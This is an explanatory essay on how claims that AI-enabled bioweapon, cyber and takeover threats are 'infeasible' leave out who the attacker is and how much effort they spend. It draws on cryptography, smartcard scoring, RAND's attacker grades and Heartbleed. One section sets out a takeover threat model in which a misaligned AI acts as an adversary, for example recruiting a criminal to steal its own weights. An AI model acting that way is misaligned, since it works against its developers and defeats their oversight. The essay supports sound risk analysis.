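# Arguments that an AI threat is infeasible, and the attacker effort they assume

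## What does it mean to call an AI threat infeasible?

An infeasibility claim is a published statement that a given route to harm is impossible or impractical. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), such claims mostly concern three fears: that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon, that it will carry out or greatly assist serious cyberattacks, and that AI systems will gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes, usually called takeover. Scientists, AI companies and sceptical commentators have all made such claims. They base them on laws of nature, on long laboratory experience, or on tests in which a team tried and failed to do the harmful thing or a harmless stand-in for it.

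People act on these claims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind decide whether a model needs special safeguards. If tests show that the model lacks the capability to cause severe harm, they argue that it needs none. This is reasonable as long as the testers drew out roughly as much capability as a real attacker would. If a real attacker is much more determined than the testers were, the company has left off safeguards that the model needed.

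A route to harm, or pathway, usually has several steps that somebody has to take. A claim that a pathway is infeasible nearly always leaves out who would attempt it, with what resources, and in how many tries. People also use "infeasible" in different senses, and it helps to separate these before checking any particular claim for those omissions.

### Four claims in one word

Philosophers have studied feasibility in ethics and politics. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) defend the principle that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible, so they must say what "feasible" means. Nobody can square the circle. Someone with no medical training cannot perform a delicate brain operation, though no law of logic or nature forbids it. A father too lazy to get out of bed on Saturday will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey game, though nothing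 prevents him from going. Security work adds a fourth case, in which people have looked for a way to do something and have not found one.

Sometimes physics or mathematics really does forbid the thing. Cryptography has a clean case, which Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, in *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, a textbook from the 1990s, call unconditional security. The designer grants the adversary unlimited computing power and asks whether the intercepted text holds enough information to recover the message. With a one-time pad (a random secret key as long as the message, which the sender uses only once) it does not. For every message m and intercepted text c,

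P(m | c) = P(m),

so the eavesdropper knows exactly as much after the interception as before it, and no budget changes that. Even here the proof covers only one goal. Someone who can tamper with the line may be able to alter the sum in an encrypted payment order without ever reading it. An impossibility proof can do without the attacker's budget, but it still needs to say what the attacker is trying to do.

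Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets, cannot have a proof like that, because an attacker with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message until one matched the ciphertext. Its users rely on what Menezes and colleagues call the historical work factor, which is the least work needed to recover the key with the best algorithm known at a given date. The true minimum may be far lower, and when they wrote, nobody had proved a sufficiently large lower bound for any public-key system. In this second sense, "infeasible" means that people have looked for a practical attack and not found one. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched, how hard and how recently, and Menezes and colleagues warn that the passage of time is not enough "if few people have given the method careful analysis".

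The third meaning is that the attack is beyond a stated kind of attacker. Cryptographers call a system computationally secure if the best known attack needs more computation, by a comfortable margin, than a "hypothesized adversary" has. By the textbook's figures, a 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a 50 MHz computer of the time ran through about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles a year. On the generous assumption that the attacker tests one key per cycle, one machine needs about 11,500 years to try every key, while ten thousand machines need a little over one year. The same attack is therefore infeasible for a hobbyist with one machine but feasible for a government agency with ten thousand. With a 128-bit key, the ten thousand machines would need some 2 × 10¹⁹ years, so the attack is infeasible for any plausible attacker, at least until somebody finds a better method.

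*The feasibility issue*, Southwood's survey of the philosophical work, describes David Wiens's related view that an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it with their "current stock of all-purpose resources", which include technology and motivation. On that view, a new tool can make an infeasible outcome feasible without any change in the laws of nature, which is roughly what people fear AI will do.

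Last, someone may grant that the harm is possible and say that nobody is likely to try. Brennan and Southwood would not count this as infeasibility at all. They propose that "feasible" means a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", and the lazy father would succeed if he tried. The distinction is easy to write down:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Their definition considers only the second factor. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that many ordinary judgements about feasibility also take account of whatever stops people from trying. Southwood's example is a champion swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish makes him unable to attempt a rescue that he would easily complete if he tried. Philosophers have not settled the matter. For someone estimating a risk, it is probably enough to keep the two factors separate, because the evidence for them is so different.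 Tests and experiments help show whether an attempt would succeed, while psychology, criminology and intelligence work help show whether anyone would make one.

The best-known recent statement of the "nobody will try" argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He calls it the best objection to his worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, but rejects it. A person who releases a pathogen may well catch it, and the work could take months even with an AI's guidance, which requires more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He also thinks that motive and ability may be negatively correlated at present, since somebody with the training to build such a weapon tends to have a career and a good deal to lose. He considers all this flimsy protection because motives change, ideologically driven terrorists have shown plenty of patience,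 and an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". More fundamentally, he argues that AI could break the correlation by giving the ability to people who already have the motive.

Amodei doesn't estimate how many such people there are, and it is hard to see where a good estimate would come from. The small number of past attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people had the ability at the time, and it doesn't show how many would have tried if attacks had been easy.

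### The parts of an adversary model

An adversary model is the description, stated or implied, of the attacker that a claim is about, which may be a person, a group, a state or an AI system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, calls for specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without them a claim of security is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. It is unfalsifiable if the defender never said which attacks count and so can dismiss any successful one as out of scope. It is trivially false if it covers every conceivable attacker, since some attacker will always succeed.

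Limits on the attacker can also be uneven. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025) points out that formal proofs about cryptographic protocols assume an adversary who is all-powerful on the network, able to intercept every message and send new ones to anyone, but who has no power outside it. Such proofs therefore don't cover an attacker who steals the computer.

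For these threats, a finer division into eight parts is useful. The goal is what counts as success; killing one person and starting an epidemic are different goals, and so are reading a message and altering it. Skill is what the attacker can do, usually as a result of practice. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target and the method, and unlike skill, it can be acquired in an afternoon from a document, an insider or an AI model. Money and time can partly substitute for each other and for skill, since a rich attacker can hire skilled people. Access is what the attacker can reach, such as a network connection, a laboratory, a regulated material or a copy of an AI model with its safeguards removed.

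Authors most easily leave out the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A method that works 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. This also complicates Brennan and Southwood's phrase "reasonable probability", since odds that would deter a surgeon may be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

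How often the attacker can start again depends on the eighth part, the consequences of a failed attempt. A failed login has almost none. A failed attack in the physical world may end in arrest, injury or death, in which case n is 1. Claims that an attack is "too expensive" also need care. Southwood rejects the view that infeasible simply means unduly costly, because whether a thing costs too much and whether anyone can do it are separate questions. An attack that costs too much for a criminal gang seeking a profit may be a small item in a state's military budget.

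### Misuse and takeover

Claims that an AI threat is infeasible concern two different adversaries. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a person deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes, so that "the user is an adversary". In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, so "the AI is an adversary". Takeover is the extreme case of misalignment. Misuse and misalignment can mix. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Shah and colleagues treat accidents separately because no one in them intends harm, so an adversary model does not apply.

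The same eight parts describe both adversaries, but the values of those parts differ greatly between them. In misuse, a person supplies the motive and the money and usually does the physical work, while the AI supplies knowledge and some skill. Fear of prison or infection still deters the person somewhat. In takeover, the skill is the AI system's own, and Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would keep it at the human level. They borrow from computer security the idea of treating the system as an untrusted insider, so its access begins with whatever its operators have granted it. Pathogens do not infect software, so the risk of infection does not deter the system. If an attempt fails, people notice and then retrain the system or switch it off.

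An argument can therefore be sound for a person using an AI system but barely apply to an AI system acting alone, or the reverse. The claim that most disturbed loners lack patience is about human beings, so it does little to rule out an attack by an AI system acting alone. A computer's lack of hands limits an AI system acting alone, but not a person using one.

### The Heartbleed challenge

Heartbleed, a settled case from ordinary computer security, shows what happens when the parts of an adversary model change. Made public in April 2014, it was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many web servers used for encryption, and it let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory. Services urgently needed to know whether those fragments could include the server's private key, which a site uses to prove its identity. If so, anyone who stole the key could impersonate the site, and nearly every affected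 service would have to replace its keys.

On 11 April, Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other sites, reported in *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) that its engineers had attacked their own test server, searched gigabytes of the data it returned and found no private key. They explained the result with a theory about where in memory the server stored its key, and wrote that stealing a key "may in fact be impossible". This was a claim of the second kind, a report of an unsuccessful search, but the theory brought it closer to the first kind.

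The same post said that failing to extract a key did not show that nobody could, but its less careful conclusion called the theft "likely, impossible" on most servers of the type Cloudflare used. Cloudflare had already begun to replace its customers' keys as a precaution. It then put a deliberately vulnerable server on the internet and invited everyone to steal the key. "We weren't sure", its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained afterwards in SC Magazine's *The Heartbleed bug works and could be a scapegoat for older breaches*.

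The first solver got the key in about nine hours, or eleven by Prince's account. Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* identifies him as Fedor Indutny, a software engineer who sent at least 2.5 million requests that day. Ilkka Mattila, of Finland's national cyber security centre, got it within an hour of Indutny, after about 100,000 requests. Two more people had it by the next morning. Cloudflare later estimated that "a dedicated attacker" could get a key from a vulnerable server within two hours.

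| Part of the adversary model | Internal test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The server's private key | The same |
| Skill | The company's own engineers | Anyone who cared to try; solvers included a developer, a security adviser and a doctoral student |
| Money | Staff time | Volunteers' own time and machines |
| Time | About a week | About nine hours to the first solution, five days in all |
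| Knowledge | The code, and a view inside the server's memory | The public code, Cloudflare's published reasoning, and each entrant's own ideas |
| Access | Full control of a quiet local machine | A network connection to a busy public server |
| Attempts | Millions of requests | More than 75 million |
| Cost of failure | None | None |

Solving the challenge took more than persistence. Indutny's requests alone were about 30% of all those the server had seen when he and Mattila had solved it, according to the challenge page that Araújo Neto (2014), in *heartbleed OpenSSL bug CVE-2014-0160*, copied to a security mailing list. But Cloudflare's own engineers had sent millions of requests too. The third solver, Rubin Xu, a doctoral student in security, avoided nearly all of that effort with a better method, which needed only the first 50 fragments he collected.

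Cloudflare attributes much of the outsiders' success to the setting. A busy server was more likely to leak the key, and its test machine had carried little traffic. Sullivan said that the company's restart of the challenge server during the day may also have helped. The theory about memory was also incomplete, and the solvers found what it had missed. Because the setting and the people changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Money and the consequences of failure hardly changed, and the outsiders had much less access than the engineers who had failed.

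Shah and colleagues call it naive to assume that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model if an AI company's own testers cannot. They point out that "a bad actor may put in much more effort", and propose giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. This is a sensible way to make up for less effort, but Cloudflare's engineers had similar advantages, with full control of the server and a view inside its memory, and they still missed a method that a student then made work on 50 fragments.

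## How do security engineers say how strong an attacker they mean?

Security engineers settle one part of the adversary model by convention: they assume the attacker knows how the system works. The convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) required that a military cipher cause its users no trouble if the enemy captured the system. Only the key has to stay secret, because its users can change it whenever they like. In 1949 Claude Shannon shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

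The argument for a system's security shouldn't rely on keeping its design secret, because designers, factory workers and soldiers all learn how the system works, some of them talk, and anyone who buys or steals a device can take it apart. Users can replace a leaked key within minutes, but replacing a leaked design means replacing every device. An engineer may still keep the design private.

Kerckhoffs's rule assumes that the attacker knows nearly everything about the system, but it doesn't specify the rest of the attacker model. Someone with enough computers may still break a cipher that satisfies the rule. Engineers have built scales to describe the attacker's time, skill and money. One of the most detailed comes from the certification of smartcards, the chips in bank cards and passports.

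### Attack potential

Smartcard makers submit their cards to independent laboratories, which attack them and report what an attack would take. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (February 2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains how to convert that report into an attack potential, a points score for the total effort a successful attack needs. (This version revises one that the European Commission had adopted, but had not yet been adopted itself.) Evaluators score the whole attack path, however many steps it has.

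Security engineers score an attack in two phases. Identification means finding an attack and showing that it works, including building any equipment it needs. This phase ends with a script, which gives step-by-step instructions for the attack. Exploitation means using the script to repeat the attack on another card of the same type, and the scoring assumes that a different person does this. ENISA calls this assumption the worst case, since rival criminal gangs may well keep their methods from each other.

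| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months (in exceptional cases) 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known only to a few individuals 9/not practical |
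| Access, as number of cards needed | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke kinds 7/8 |
| Special test cards | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

In this scheme, an expert can devise new techniques or adapt complex ones to a new target, while a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings that a manual describes. The scheme classes equipment mostly by price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. It counts the number of attempts as part of access, because some attacks work on only a fraction of cards and others destroy many cards before one succeeds.

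The points grow much more slowly than the effort. In the identification column, each step from an hour to a day, to a week, to a month adds one point, although the time grows by a factor of 4 to 24. The points therefore behave roughly like a logarithm, and adding them is a crude way of multiplying one kind of effort by another.

The points for knowledge are in tension with Kerckhoffs's rule, since a maker can earn up to nine of them by keeping its design secret. ENISA limits this credit. A maker earns no points for information that is on the internet or that it gives to every customer, and a claim that information is sensitive or critical requires an audit of the sites where the maker holds it.

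Laboratories can save time with special test cards, which have some protections switched off or contain a key that the evaluator already knows. Evaluators then score the attack twice. The first score covers the attack as they performed it and includes points for how hard such cards would be to obtain. The second estimates what an outsider would need without the cards. Evaluators normally use the lower score. In effect, the scheme assigns points to the kind of advantage that Shah and colleagues want AI companies to give their testers.

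A total of 0 to 15 earns the card no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High. Each rating corresponds to the strongest attacker that the card resists. A card rated Basic withstands attackers with basic attack potential, but the rating doesn't cover stronger ones.

The scheme's term for infeasible is "not practical", which it defines as "not exploitable within a timescale that would be useful to an attacker". If any factor is rated "not practical", the whole attack path is rated High. ENISA gives two examples to show that the timescale depends on the attacker's goal. If a bank cancels a card within days of its loss, a thief who needs a week to extract that card's own key gains nothing. But an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card contains a key that the entire system shares. ENISA suggests three to five years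 as a general figure, roughly how long a generation of cards stays in use, but prefers to decide case by case.

For the number of cards there is a formula. If the maker produces n cards, identification stops being practical at

min(2,000, n / (1 + (log₁₀ n)²))

cards, rounded down. Exploitation has a limit of 500 in place of 2,000 and a cube in place of the square. For a product run of 20,000 the limits are 1,025 and 248 cards. Few publications about AI risk put a number on how many tries make an attack impractical.

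Evaluators rarely attack a product for more than three months. That is far longer than the week or so that Cloudflare's engineers spent on Heartbleed, but a patient attacker could take longer still. The three months reflect the laboratory's budget, and evaluators may not assume that the attacker has the same limit. They must estimate how long the easiest attack they found would take, whether or not they completed it. They may use the top time band, over four months, only if measurements, rather than intuition or a lucky success, support the extrapolation.

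### A worked score

Suppose that a laboratory finds a way to read the key from an invented card, using only public information and fewer than ten cards.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month | 3 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Standard | 2 |
| Other factors | Nothing scarce | 0 | Nothing scarce | 0 |
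| Total | | 11 | | 7 |

The attack scores 11 + 7 = 18, so the card is rated Basic. If somebody releases software, perhaps an AI model, that lets a proficient person do the expert's part of the identification, expertise falls from 5 points to 2, the total falls to 15, and the same card gets no rating. The software itself adds no points, because ordinary software counts as standard equipment and evaluators score only the most demanding class of equipment that an attack needs, which is already specialised here.

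The three-point drop moved the card into a different band only because it started near the edge of one. A card at 30 would drop to 27 and remain Moderate, even though the tool had made the attack easier by the same amount.

The single total also doesn't show how the effort is divided between the person who discovers an attack and those who repeat it. Discovering this attack takes 11 points of effort and has to be done only once, while everyone who later obtains the script needs only 7. An attack that took 7 points to discover and 11 to repeat would also score 18, but publishing its script would help other criminals much less. In the extreme case, the discoverer extracts a master key common to all the cards, and exploitation then scores zero. The exploitation score by itself is probably a better guide than the total to how widely an attack will spread.

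Car makers use a related method under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity released in August 2021. They rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the three approaches the standard permits. Analysts can add up points for attack potential, apply a formula from a common scoring system for software flaws, or consider how far away the attacker can be, with remote attacks counting as more feasible. In the points version, up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*).

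The labels have the opposite meaning from those for smartcards, because a "high" rating is now bad for the maker. The whole attack also gets one score instead of a separate score for each phase. If the invented attack were on a car component that the attacker owns, it would score 1 point for a month's work, 6 for an expert and 4 for specialised equipment. The total of 11 means high feasibility, as does the 8 it would score with the new software. That software made the smartcard lose its rating, but it wouldn't change the car component's, which was already in the worst band.

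### RAND's five grades of attacker

A points system suits a laboratory testing one product. A company that has to defend its offices, staff and networks faces too many attack paths to score each one, and may find it easier to describe the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, defines five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, for operations to steal the weights of advanced AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses these definitions for the theft of research ideas.

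| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
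| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; the insider has significant access | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
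| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state help | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

Each definition sets an upper limit, and each grade includes all the capabilities of the grades below it. The grades apply to operations, so the same intelligence agency might mount an OC5 operation against one target and a much cheaper one against another. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5.

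OC3 is the strangest grade because it covers both a group of ten professional hackers and a single employee who may have no hacking skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues justify this by saying that robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. That makes sense for someone buying protection, but someone claiming that an attack is beyond an OC3 attacker would do better to say which of the two they mean.

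RAND had experts rate 38 methods of attack for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). The rating estimates the chance that a single operation could carry out the method against an average technology company with ordinary security. The researchers disregarded an expert's opinion that a method was infeasible for some grade if real cases showed otherwise. They noted that even some senior security specialists don't know of certain tools or assume they are impossible. One example is a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

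An attacker with a low grade can still carry out a serious theft. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and getting information from former employees. These methods work mainly because of the defender's mistakes. Anyone who says a theft "requires a state" is therefore assuming something about how well the victim is defended, as well as how capable the thief is.

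### Why a claim needs a date and a budget

Effort scores go out of date, and the smartcard scheme allows for this. When a laboratory invents a new attack technique, the time and expertise spent developing it count towards the score only until a date that the certification authorities set. After that, evaluators treat the technique as known, and the same card design may score lower.

The best-known dispute over such an estimate concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977. Its key has 56 bits, which gives 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible values. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, described a machine that would try them all. It had a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, so a full search would take

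7.2 × 10¹⁶ / 10¹² = 72,000 seconds,

or 20 hours, and on average the machine would find the key in half that. They put its cost at about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. A workshop that the Bureau had convened in 1976 was far less worried. Its participants put the cost several times higher and thought such a machine unlikely before 1990.

In July 1998 a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found the key to a public DES challenge in 56 hours. The machine cost less than $250,000. It had more than 1,500 custom chips and tested about 90 billion keys a second, so searching every key would have taken about nine days. The group built it partly to answer US officials, who had said that reading a single DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months.

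The 1998 machine used Diffie and Hellman's method of trying every key, but with better chips. Judged by budget alone, an attack that required OC5 in 1977 was within OC3's means 21 years later. In 1977, "DES is secure" and "DES is insecure" were both defensible, depending on which attacker the speaker had in mind. The cost estimates were much more useful because a reader could compare them with an attacker's budget and revise them as chip prices fell.

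An estimate can also fail because somebody finds a better method. RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that the public key contains a number N = pq, where p and q are secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can compute (p − 1)(q − 1) and use it to find the private key, even if the software using RSA has no flaw. Although multiplying the primes is easy, recovering them from a large N takes an enormous amount of computation, as far as anyone has shown publicly.

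The effort needed to factor large numbers has changed quickly. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a challenge number with 250 digits, which according to Scientific American took several months and tens of thousands of computers. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit challenge number, which has 270 digits, 16 days after the previous record, RSA-260 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis had used the AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 processor-years, which implies about 1,100 processors running at once. A large company has that many, and the ones Weis used were idle.

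In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on 1024-bit RSA, an outdated key length that some older systems still use. AI agents found both, guided by DeepMind researchers and two outside cryptographers, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, describes the results. The first is for an attacker who can get a device to sign messages of the attacker's choosing and wants to forge another signature. In a test on an isolated simulation, the agents' program matched an earlier academic result with 3.5 times less computing time. It used less than a thousandth of the computation needed to recover the key. The second is for attackers who want to factor many keys of the same length. They can share much of the calculation among the keys, and the new method cuts the average computation for each additional key about thirtyfold compared with earlier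 methods.

These results make it hard to name one price for "breaking RSA-1024". Forging a signature can be more than a thousand times cheaper than recovering a key, and the average price per key is very different for an attacker who wants one key and an attacker who wants thousands. A useful claim would include the attacker's goal, the number of victims and the deadline, as well as the budget.

DeepMind considered keys of 2048 bits or more safe, as Kovacs (2026) also reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Within a month, on 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, notes that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that there is no public evidence of a break of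 RSA-2048. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, unpublished results from both OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning, and the US National Security Agency advised users to move to newer kinds of encryption. Outsiders can only use published methods to estimate the cheapest attack, and better unpublished ones apparently exist at the moment.

### Weak points of the scales

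The scores are less exact than they look. The laboratory, the certification body and the developer discuss a smartcard's final score, and if they cannot agree, the certification body decides. The developer may challenge the evaluators' figures and has an interest in a higher total. A group of industry experts drew up the tables, and ENISA expects to revise them as computers become more powerful and tools become cheaper.

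The tables depend on the judgment of the group that wrote them. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the points method for cars with HEAVENS, a rival scheme that leaves out elapsed time. They ran all 256 combinations of the four factors that the schemes share, after choosing rules to bring the results as close together as they could. The feasibility rating still differed in 67 cases, about a quarter, though never by more than one level. They add that different experts will choose different inputs for the same attack, and that no scoring system can correct this. RAND's experts also agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5, the grades that matter most for the worst attacks.

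Laboratories can also score only attacks that somebody has thought of. The smartcard document catalogues attack methods but warns that the list is not exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for more. RAND assumes that state agencies have methods unknown to its experts. Several national security specialists told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on detected attacks will therefore tend to underestimate strong attackers.

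Cost estimates have another problem when the attacker is a state. Buying or developing a way into a popular web browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one and uses it repeatedly pays far less for each new operation. The full price that people usually quote is therefore the wrong figure to compare with the agency's budget.

None of this accounts for the number of attackers. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and its researchers warn that at least one success is more likely if there are many operations. This applies whether the operations come from one attacker or several groups, so a company could be reassured by a low score and still have its secrets stolen within a year.

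The point systems don't account for the risk of arrest or injury, or for other reasons an attacker might hold back. This matters little for a smartcard, which a thief can attack at home, but would matter a good deal for anything dangerous to handle. RAND combines willingness and ability in one score, so a low score may mean that a group could not carry out an attack or that it would not take the risk. A reader would have to ask the experts which they meant.

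The OC grades assume that an attacker's people, time and money increase together, but with AI they don't have to. In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers. The attack halves the effective key size, so work that should take about 2ⁿ steps takes about 2^(n/2). One employee directed the project. Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* reports that the employee was not an expert in the relevant mathematics and that the work took 60 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that using the model cost roughly $100,000.

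The attack used the people and time of an OC1 effort, but its budget was a hundred times the OC1 limit and falls in OC3. Its expertise doesn't fit either level well, because most of it came from the model. The model's assessments of feasibility were also unreliable. Two of its agents examined the idea behind the attack in parallel, and Security Affairs reports that one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work.

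## How do biosecurity analysts judge who could make a biological weapon?

Biosecurity analysts grade attackers in words, without a table of points like the smartcard laboratories', and mostly by kind: a lone person, a small group, a well-funded group or a state. One of the most careful public descriptions of how to do this is *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, published in 2018 by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee wanted to know which uses of synthetic biology deserved the most concern. Synthetic biology means engineering living things, often by writing or editing their DNA.

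One biosecurity assessment judged each application of a technology by how easy the technology is to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what the attackers would need, and how well a country could prevent the attack or limit the damage. It divided the attackers' needs into expertise, resources and "organizational footprint", meaning the people, equipment and premises the work requires. Fewer people can carry out an attack that needs a lot of these, and a large footprint also makes somebody more likely to notice. Whether a plot is practical therefore depends on the attacker. An individual might take an extremely long time to learn everything it requires, while a dedicated team with the right mix of training could be ready much sooner.

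These kinds of attacker can't be neatly ranked by capability. The committee points out that one rich individual may have more money than a group backed by a poor state, and that someone with very little money might still get access to advanced equipment by enrolling on a degree course or taking a job. Unlike in RAND's grades for hackers, an attacker here often has skill, money or access without the other two, so the label "lone person" means little unless the author also states what that person can do and get access to.

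The framework covers other parts of the adversary model under different headings. The number of attempts comes under usefulness as a weapon, where the committee notes that the barrier is lower for attackers who can try more than once. The consequences of failure come under prevention, since people may hold back if investigators could trace an attack to them. The committee left out what real groups want and what they can do, because finding out would probably have required classified information. It therefore graded the requirements a hypothetical attacker would have to meet, and someone with a security clearance has to judge whether any real attacker meets them.

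The scales have no numbers. The committee discussed one capability, placed it on a line from low to high, placed the next one relative to it, and continued through about a dozen. It drew a wider bar where it was less certain, then divided the line into five bands. Leaving out numbers plausibly made it easier for the experts to agree, but such a ranking can't support an infeasibility claim, because it shows only that the lowest item is less worrying than the others. If a new tool made everything on the list ten times easier, the order would stay the same.

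### Denmark's 2026 assessment

Denmark's latest national assessment of man-made biological threats, from June 2026, directly addresses AI. It was published by the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, the national biosecurity authority, which licenses laboratories and companies to work with sensitive biological materials. Sørensen (2026) describes the assessment in English in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* and adds many of her own opinions.

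She says the centre divides attackers mainly by training. AI gives people without a professional background a limited advantage. Chatbots still make things up, so someone who already knows the answer has to check their output, and the centre expects it will be a while before they are much use to people with no hands-on experience. Competent attackers gain significantly, especially in developing new weapons, because AI in specialised research tools can help them predict experimental results. Sørensen complains that AI companies have written their safety thresholds largely around unsophisticated users, and suspects this is because novices are the easiest attackers to test.

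The centre also borrows the term "operative pressure" from counter-terrorism to describe making materials, equipment and expertise hard to obtain, which forces hostile people to work in secret and under poor conditions. The defender therefore partly controls the attacker's resources.

According to Sørensen, the assessment concludes that risk depends increasingly on intention and less on limits of technology and access. That is a problem for claims that a threat is infeasible, because it makes whether anyone would attempt an attack matter more and whether the attempt would succeed matter less, and the public evidence about intentions is very poor.

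The centre estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide hold a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses, and notes that the pool is growing. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) offer a figure of the same size as reassurance, writing that by some estimates only 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. How reassuring that is depends on how many of them want to cause mass harm. If one in 10,000 did, there would be three of them, and if one in a million did, there would probably be none. Like Amodei, Sørensen thinks that such specialists have held back partly because they had careers to lose, and she worries that automation could take those careers away. She calls this conjecture, and that description seems right.

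ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a summary of a policy analysis, divides attackers differently, into those a government can block and those it has to deter. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter. The analysis proposes nine layers of defence to cover both kinds of attacker.

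Put side by side, these accounts give roughly the following picture, though none of them uses exactly these four grades.

| Attacker | Skill | Resources | What is likely to hold them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone person | Anything from none to a doctorate, but rarely the whole range | Usually small, with wide exceptions | Missing skills; controls on information and materials |
| Small group | Can combine a few specialities | Some money and modest premises | Gaps between the specialities; police attention |
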